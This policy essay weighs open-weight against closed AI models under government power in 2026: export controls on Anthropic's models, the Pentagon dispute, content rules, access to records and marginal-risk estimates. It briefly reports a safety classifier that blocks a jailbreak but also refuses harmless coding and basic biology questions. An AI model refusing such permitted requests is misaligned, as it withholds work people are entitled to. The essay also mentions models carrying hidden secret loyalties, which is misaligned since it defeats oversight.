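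The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Export law clearly covers sending someone a model's weights, but Fable 5's weights never left the servers, and users only sent prompts and received answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology, since the department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Anthropic, threatened with "prompt criminal and civil penalties", complied the evening the controls were imposed. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted them. A government can therefore control a closed model for some time on doubtful authority, because the provider may not dare to wait for a court to rule.

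### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, which Semafor put at more than 100 American companies and agencies. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anyone not on the list had to wait, including allied governments, and European officials complained that they depended on decisions made in Washington.

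The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

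Fable 5 also behaved differently because Anthropic, working closely with the government, had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often, and those go to Opus 4.8 instead. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions too, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

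In under three weeks, the government switched a model off, chose who could regain access, influenced its answers and got Anthropic to promise reports about its users. It used the last two powers narrowly. The new safeguards targeted cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised to report malicious activity, not to give officials general access to conversations.

### If the weights had been public

| Government power | Closed model | Open weights run by a hosting company | Open weights on the user's own machines |
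|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | One order to the developer | An order to each host, which may be abroad | Requires finding each copy |
| Choose who may use it | The developer checks accounts | Each host checks accounts | Very difficult after release |
| Shape its answers | The developer changes the model or its filters | A host can add filters; users can switch hosts | Possible only before release, and users can retrain the model |
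| Obtain records of use | The developer holds them | The host holds them | Only the user holds them |

If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, Lutnick could still have ordered the company to close its own service, and he might have found a way to stop American hosts from serving the model. But hosts abroad, and organisations with their own copies and enough chips, could have kept running it. Export law would also have been harder to use, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

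Opponents of restriction see this as a good reason for open weights. A business running its own copy would not have lost its software over a dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. The Cato Institute argues that open models can be critical to preventing top-down control, which could let a government interfere with access to information and services.

Supporters of restriction draw the opposite conclusion. If Fable 5's weights had been released, its classifiers would not have come with them, so anyone with a copy would have had something close to Mythos 5. If the jailbreak had revealed a grave danger, nobody could have withdrawn those copies or added a classifier to them.

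Judging by Anthropic's tests, the order did little good. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If Kimi K2.7 did, as Anthropic found, the department had restricted a product but not the capability it was worried about. But the two sides disagreed about the facts in mid-June, and a mistaken order could be reversed within weeks, while the publication of a dangerous model could not be reversed. This is the best argument for keeping some models closed, though it depends on officials being willing to admit a mistake.

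### The request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

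The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It is unclear how much control the government had over the list. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration was approving customers case by case, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending networks. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

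The White House denied having any say over the date. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary path. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse, but the same government had taken a competitor's product off the market less than two weeks before.

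### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, officials wanted fewer restrictions on a model and feared that its developer had too much control over it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, later in a version called Claude Gov. The contracts banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February 2026 that he would designate it a supply chain risk unless it agreed within three days. He warned that he might instead use the Defense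 Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. Formal designations under two laws followed in March, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

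In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government and had denied the company a fair process. She also pointed out that threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, was inconsistent with calling the company a threat.

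On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the outcomes differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system, while the law in the Washington case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training restrictions into Claude, however good its motives. The judges said they did not disagree with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

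The majority's reading could apply to many other companies. The National Law Review points out that a supplier might count as a risk just because it can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could use the law against any contractor that enforced terms it disliked. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

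The designation affects military purchases and contractors, and the public can still use Claude. But it is evidence that a government may punish a provider for the limits it sets on its model. The Pentagon's complaint also resembles the argument for open weights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A department that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could do its own retraining. The Pentagon already had some of this independence with Claude Gov. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no access to the model once it was running in a national security system, and could enforce its two restrictions only through the contract.

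### Control over what models say

China has the clearest rules on content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that might, among other things, incite people to overthrow the state. Under a technical standard published in 2024 for checking compliance, a company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. It also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

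Chinese developers can meet these rules partly through training, so the effects can remain in the weights that people download abroad. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, users found that it avoided subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In February, the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Open weights did not prevent the Chinese government from influencing the model, but they let others undo some of that influence. Users who don't know about the problem, or don't retrain the model, still get the original answers.

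American rules on political content are much weaker. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies to government purchases, but a developer might also change its public model because maintaining two versions costs money. In the same month Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. Neither measure dictates what public chatbots must say about politics, but Bailey's demands show that an official may try to penalise an answer he dislikes.

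Some government control over what chatbots say is ordinary consumer protection. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Officials could enforce such a rule against a company offering an open-weight model to the public, but they could hardly enforce it against someone running one alone at home.

### Access to records

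Closed providers hold records that governments can demand. In October 2025 Forbes described what seems to have been the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify someone from their ChatGPT prompts. Investigators of a child abuse website already knew what the suspect had typed. This was a targeted search, like those police have long made of email.

A court order can also cover far more people. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. For several months, the order prevented most ChatGPT users from having their conversations permanently erased. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September, and the order did not give the conversations to the government.

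Safety measures can add to the records that AI providers keep on their users. Before the June order, Anthropic had already required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. After the order, it promised to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse. In China, general rules require providers to keep records of users' illegal activity and report it to the authorities.

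Open weights protect people from such demands only if they run the model themselves, because hosting companies can keep records too.

### Could a regulator be independent of the president?

Someone who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but doesn't trust the president with that power, might want an independent agency to hold it. The Supreme Court made this much harder on 29 June 2026, the day before the department lifted the controls on Fable 5.

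In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect such officials from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect the heads of agencies that make binding rules for private companies, decide cases against them or sue them. The court kept an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its particular history.

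The lawyer Ben Rossen, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, applied the ruling to an imaginary Frontier AI Commission that could license training, require tests and order pauses. The president could dismiss its leaders at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this power keeps officials accountable to the president, and the president to the people, according to the Texas Standard. Voters can in principle punish a president who misuses an AI regulator, but they may have to wait years, and they may never learn about a private letter to one company.

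Congress can still make it harder to abuse the power. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, would have politicians decide how safe models must be, and private technical bodies, overseen by the government, judge whether a model meets that standard. The June order came from the Commerce Department, which was never independent, so *Slaughter* did not make it possible. But the ruling removes one of the more obvious ways to prevent another such order, which is to give the power to an independent agency.

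### Would restricting open weights add to this control?

No restriction on open weights caused the events of 2026. Americans could download any open-weight model when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and they still lost access to Fable 5 because of his letter. These cases show what governments can do to closed models, but they can't show that limiting open models would give governments more power, because none of them lets us compare people's choices before and after such a limit.

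The argument that restrictions would give governments more control depends on what else people could use. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to Opus 4.8, a model from another closed provider, or an open-weight model. If the government had already banned American hosts from offering Chinese models, many users would have depended on American companies, to which the same department could send the same kind of letter. A general ban on open weights would also have removed American open-weight models.

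Milder rules would give governments much less control. If K3's successor were tested before release and the developer then published it, people would be just as free to run it. The House chairmen's proposals would not affect most people's choices.

The size of the effect also depends on who runs the model. Because several companies hosted K3 from the start, an official who wanted to cut it off would have needed several orders instead of one, and some hosts might have been beyond reach. This gives users some protection, but an organisation that runs the model on its own chips is much safer from such orders. Foreign governments may have the most to gain from this independence. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch". A European hospital using a closed American model depends on the Commerce Department as well as the developer, and it could avoid this dependence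 by running open weights on its own machines.

### Dispersing power and keeping a way to stop a model

One argument for spreading control over AI comes from people worried about AI's dangers. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warn that advanced AI could help a few people seize control of a country. Coups have normally needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader whose AI systems could fight, plan and administer would depend less on soldiers and officials.

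Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that remains when others start to use it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better at strategy, weapons design or hacking than anyone else's. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are best placed to do these things. The researchers recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, checking models for secret loyalties, and building government AI to obey the law.

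The argument supports the fear that restrictions could concentrate power, but it doesn't necessarily support publishing weights. Courts, legislatures and rival companies could have access to a powerful model without anyone posting it online. Public weights would let more outsiders check the model for a secret loyalty, although finding one would be hard. Publishing weights would do little against a group whose private model was far ahead of anything public, and it would also give the published model to other small groups with violent aims. Open weights are a better safeguard when the best public model is close to the best private one, but then the published model is also more dangerous.

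The opposing argument is that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous model, and that an elected government has a better claim to decide than a company that profits from selling it. Governments already stop dangerous products in other industries. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, though airlines had bought the planes and wanted to fly them. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, even though it was the target in June, but wants the law to set a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, along with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

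The order of June 2026 had few of these protections. Lutnick gave Anthropic little detail, asked for no interagency review and could change the list of approved users at any time. Congress could require published reasons, an outside technical assessment, rapid review by a court and an expiry date. It could also let officials stop a model without giving them any say over its political answers or general access to conversations. Officials could use such a law on a closed model after release, but they would have to use it on an open-weight model before publication, when they know less about how people will use the model and have less evidence to show a judge.

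## Do open weights spread power in practice?

So far, open weights have spread the use of AI much further than the ability to produce it. Published weights have given companies, universities and governments some control over AI, but the chips still come from a handful of manufacturers, and few organisations could train a replacement for the model they downloaded.

### Lower prices, more suppliers and private data

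In the July 2026 industry letter, which Microsoft hosts, companies argued that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying a leading developer's prices for every task. A business could reserve the most expensive model for its hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for the rest. The nearly 200 startups that had written to the president two days earlier wanted to keep access to the Chinese models, which are among the cheapest.

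Prices fall because the developer of an open-weight model has no monopoly on selling access to it. Any company with servers can offer the model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the House chairmen's report, which found that American models were priced at up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The chairmen did not estimate what companies spend when they run a model on their own machines. A model's licence can limit competition. Most of the companies hosting Kimi K3 on its first day charged the same price as Moonshot. Large resellers need Moonshot's agreement, so it may be able to discourage them from charging less. It would not have this power over resellers of a model released under the Apache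 licence.

Open weights also make a business less dependent on one supplier. Anysphere built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot cannot retire that copy or raise its price. Airbnb told the House investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", compared with the "full flexibility" of open ones.

Developers began to advertise this independence after the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promoting it as a model that any enterprise could download and run. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models must have been in development long before the order, so the order probably influenced how they were marketed more than how they were built.

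Control of data is the third benefit the signatories claimed. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for their copyright lawsuit. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the case to show that a provider's records can end up with its opponents in court. It also cites a July essay by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who argued that customers of closed models give up business knowledge as well as money. A company can keep its data from a provider only if it runs the model on hardware it controls. That is becoming easier for medium-sized models. Laptops announced in May have up to 128 gigabytes of memory and can run models of about 120 billion parameters, though K3 is more than 20 times larger than that.

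### How much people use open models

Most published figures on use come from the marketplace OpenRouter. According to the House report that Uren summarises, open-weight models received 60% of the tokens that OpenRouter's American customers sent in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese.

OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who compare models and switch between them, so they probably care more about price than most users do. Its figures leave out the people who use ChatGPT directly, more than 760 million a week judging by a comparison in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, which is why the House chairmen warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Mozilla's survey, which found closed AI ahead among large enterprises, counts how many have adopted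 each kind of model, not how much they use it.

Estimates for the whole world are weaker. War on the Rocks (2026) reported that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. OpenRouter published very similar figures for its own traffic that December, with Chinese open models reaching nearly 30% in some weeks, so the reported share probably doesn't represent all global use. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over 700 million times, but that count can include many downloads of the same file by one company's automated systems.

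In 2025 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that there was about an 80% chance that a startup using open models was using a Chinese one. He based this on the companies that pitched to his firm.

Open models can process a large share of tokens but earn a small share of the money. If closed models cost ten times as much per token, open models with 60% of the tokens would earn only about 13% of the spending. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

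OpenRouter's customers also gained lower prices and a choice of suppliers but not control of their data, because a hosting company handled every request.

### What stays closed when the weights are open

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, object to sorting AI systems into open and closed. They divide a system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open and may belong to a different company. K3 looks like this under their scheme:

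| Component | How open it is for K3 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Mostly closed; K3 needs at least eight of the newest chips | Chip companies and the owners of data centres |
| Data | Closed | Moonshot |
| Source code | Partly open; the public can run K3 but not repeat its training | Moonshot and outside projects such as vLLM |
| Weights | Open, with conditions for large businesses | Anyone with a copy |
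| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | Open to anyone running K3 | Whoever runs the model |
| Operational controls and records, such as filters and logs | Open to anyone running K3 | Whoever runs the model |
| Applications | Anyone may build one, but few can reach many customers | Companies that already have users |
| Labour | Closed; Moonshot's staff know how to train the next version | Moonshot and a few rivals |

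Compute is the most concentrated of these. Nobel and colleagues name Nvidia and Google as the dominant chip designers, Taiwan's TSMC as the manufacturer, and the Dutch company ASML as the supplier of essential equipment. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software, which makes it difficult to switch to other chips. Electricity is also scarce, and in some regions a new data centre may wait five to seven years for a grid connection. K3 also runs on AMD's chips, which makes it a little less dependent on Nvidia, but TSMC makes the chips for both companies.

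Releasing a model's weights also does little to help other companies reach users. Nobel and colleagues point to Google's release of Android, which attracted app developers and customers without producing new competitors to Google in operating systems. A small company can build an assistant on K3, but it has to win users who may already have one in the Microsoft or Google software they use every day.

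All this was concentrated before Moonshot released K3, however, and keeping K3 closed would not have dispersed any of it. The release gave anyone able to run the model control of the weights, the system prompt, and the operational controls and records. These matter most to the argument about government control, because American officials controlled Fable 5 through the access checks, filters and misuse reports that Anthropic managed. But officials could still put pressure on K3's hosts through the few companies that supply them with chips.

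### Who trains the next model?

A downloaded model doesn't improve much by itself. If nobody published a better open model than K3.1 Pro for a year, its three-month lag would grow to about 15 months. A hospital that uses it to sort documents might not mind, but a company competing with users of newer models probably would.

Many governments already face this problem with Meta, an American company. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, tracks government-backed projects to make countries less dependent on foreign AI. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 of them in 67 countries. Most projects that disclose their base model fine-tune a foreign open-weight one, because training a competitive model from scratch is too expensive. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their base model use Meta's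 Llama.

Meta has since become less willing to publish its models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and it kept its Muse Spark 1.1 model closed. It now plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which may give these countries a good successor to Llama, but they cannot make Meta release one. The Manhattan Institute argues that American developers' irregular releases are a main reason programmers choose Chinese models. It proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests.

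Some countries train their own models instead. About 40% of the model projects that CNAS tracks train a model from scratch. All of these models are far behind the best, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, and the result translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

South Korea's A.X K1 shows how much independence this can give a country. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the 519-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens of data that it selected itself, and released the weights under the Apache licence. Korea therefore controls the data, the weights and the staff. But the consortium trained the model for about 73 days on as many as 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though one of its members is a Korean chip company. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS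 concludes that a country that builds data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

New American suppliers of open models have also appeared. State of AI reports that the startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion in 2025, with Nvidia among its backers, to become what the company calls America's open frontier lab. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model under the Apache licence, which the Atlantic Council called the strongest Western open model at the time. Amazon's Ergo has appeared since then. With more suppliers, open releases are less likely to stop altogether, but each of these companies needs some other way to earn back the cost of training.

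### Dependence on China

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and critics fear that countries relying on them will trade dependence on the United States for dependence on China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans of this. Chinmayi Sharma, one of Nobel's co-authors, compared the models in Lawfare to the cheap telecommunications equipment Chinese companies sold to developing countries. Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. At a CNAS event covered in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), one speaker feared a "Huawei model on steroids", in which countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American technology.

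The comparison fits a country that buys Chinese data centres, chips and models together, but it fits weights alone less well. A telephone company needs spare parts and repairs from the manufacturer, whereas a ministry with a copy of K3 needs nothing further from Moonshot to keep running it, and can run it on American chips. The ministry still depends on Chinese developers for better versions, and unless it retrains the weights, it inherits whatever Moonshot trained into them, including any political censorship.

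China's October draft on export controls could keep some better versions of its open models from being released abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models trained on what China calls "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. K3 and the largest version of Qwen 3.8 have more than 2 trillion parameters, so their successors could need a licence, though open-source exports might receive one automatically.

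In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, which would affect the foreign governments and companies that rely on them. Evidence from before October also supports this view. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. ChinaTalk adds that in recent years the control list has mostly covered technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing could stop the supply, not a decision to do so. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro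 a few weeks later supports that reading.

China also has reasons to keep the models open. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American chip restrictions and a way to build a market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards. A sudden halt would damage all three aims. It would also affect some countries more than others. CNAS found Qwen in national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. A project that needs only a small Qwen model would be less exposed to the proposed limits than a company that wants each new version of K3.

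The supply of Chinese models also depends on the US government. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips. Tighter chip controls could therefore delay or weaken the next open model without any rule on weights. Americans who want to keep downloading better Chinese models depend on decisions by the US and Chinese governments, either of which could cut off the supply without inspecting private computers.

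### When a government downloads the weights

Soldiers, police and intelligence agencies can download open weights too. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta objected that its licence prohibited military use, but Meta could never have enforced those terms against the Chinese army, as The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) points out. The researchers' paper doesn't show that any military unit used the tool.

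In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a surveillance program. The program was meant to find posts about protests in Western countries and report them to the Chinese authorities, and it seemed to run on one of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI discovered it only because the users had also turned to a closed service, where the company could see their requests.

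Chinese military organisations have since taken an interest in domestic models. In 2025 the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Just Security (2026) describes the Chinese military's adoption of these models as a threat to Americans.

Other governments use open weights too. According to the Atlantic Council, Palantir and Nvidia have announced a system for running Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models for American government agencies, which will own the weights they produce. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Ukraine chose Google's Gemma as the base for its national language model. Because Ukraine is at war, it has reason to want a model that no foreign company can switch off.

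Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments pose the same danger whether they use open or closed models, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army. This is convincing for China, whose government could obtain Moonshot's or Alibaba's weights even if they weren't public. It is less convincing for a repressive government with no strong AI developers of its own. Without open weights, such a government might have to buy access from a company that could refuse, keep records or later cut it off.

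Open weights make it harder for a state to control which models its citizens use, but they also strengthen the state by freeing it from developers' restrictions, such as the two that Anthropic placed on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

### Commercial interests

Nearly every company in the dispute would gain from the policy it supports. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia can sell more chips if many organisations run their own models than if a few laboratories run them all. Microsoft rents out the computers on which customers run open models, and startups want cheap models to build on. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give models away while its rivals have to charge for theirs. Nobel and colleagues add that releasing Llama encouraged outsiders to build tools for Meta's designs and helped the company recruit researchers.

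OpenAI's interests are mixed. It sells closed models, but in August 2025 it released open-weight models under the Apache licence, its first since GPT-2. It signed the July letter, which defends distillation as a normal technique, but has accused DeepSeek of breaching its terms by distilling its models. Anthropic sells only closed models and did not sign the letter. Hindustan Times argues that Anthropic's preferred policies, such as chip controls and mandatory safety tests, favour companies that already have the computing power.

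Critics of Anthropic call this regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* similarly criticizes the leaders of closed laboratories for portraying their more open competitors as inherently risky. The charge is plausible, because an established company can profit from rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. But a company's motive for supporting a rule isn't evidence that the rule is bad. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold more when the shops were closed.

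Anthropic and the signatories of the July letter agree that nobody can recall published weights, and that is true no matter who profits from it. Interests matter more when a company is the only source of the evidence. For example, outsiders should be cautious about Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards and about claims from Nvidia's industry association that it may not be feasible to track chips. A statement that goes against a company's interests deserves somewhat more trust. Amodei, for instance, opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models even though, as he pointed out, the ban would have protected Anthropic from competition.

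Whether a rule would entrench the largest companies depends mostly on how much it costs and who has to pay. A $2 million safety test would add 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million training project but double the cost of a university's $2million project. A rule that applied only to the largest projects would exempt the university but still burden a company such as Moonshot.

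## How much danger do open weights add to what already exists?

Whether a safety test or a limit on publication is worthwhile depends on how much harm it would prevent, which is usually less than all the harm people could do with the model. Someone who can't get Kimi K3 may still have a search engine, a closed model and last year's open models, and may be able to commit the same crime with those. The harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do with these alternatives is its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote for a group of governments, recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk is the way to judge the risks of openness.

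As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. For a common crime, this is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success. Releasing a model's weights can change all three. It can also help people defend themselves, so the marginal risk may be negative.

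### Six steps and seven early studies

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, which they adapted from computer security:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone criminal sending personalised emails is a different threat from an intelligence service.
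2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with web search, older software and closed models, whose own safeguards sometimes fail.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI.
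6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

The researchers then applied the steps to seven studies, published between 2019 and 2023, that others had cited as evidence of danger. All were incomplete except one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A 2023 study of biological weapons tested whether an open model could help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus, but did not compare the model's answers with what the same people could find online. A study of cyberattacks gave no evidence that an open model had contributed to one. A study of disinformation showed that AI made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which is probably much larger.

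Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study can still be correct, but can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk. In a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they called an MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it didn't compare open models with closed models or web search. Several of Kapoor's colleagues worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but anyone can check the group's scoring against the studies.

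The verdict is now mainly of historical interest, because the studies concerned models far weaker than K3. The six steps are still useful, but the researchers acknowledged that they don't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and cover only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of computer break-in, and each success costs the victim $100,000. A developer is about to publish an open model that would raise the success rate to 6%, for a total loss of $6 million a year. The model's marginal risk depends on what the attackers would otherwise have used.

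| What attackers would have without the new model | Success rate | Yearly loss | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2% | $2 million | $4 million |
| Web search and closed models | 4% | $4 million | $2 million |
| Web search, closed models and open models already released | 5% | $5 million | $1 million |

Two people who agree on every number in this table could still give answers that differ by a factor of four, depending on which row they use. The first row measures what AI as a whole has added, and the second measures what all open releases together have added to closed ones. The last row is the right one for deciding whether to release this model, because withholding it would not take the older tools away.

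Marginal risk also depends on timing. If a competitor were going to publish an equally good model three months later, this release would only bring the extra losses forward by three months, and its marginal risk would be $250,000. On the other hand, more people might attempt the crime if they could use a model that keeps no logs and has no accounts to suspend, an effect that comparing the models' test scores would not show. With 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, the yearly loss would be $9 million, and the marginal risk would be $4 million even by the last row.

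### Can many small risks add up to a large one?

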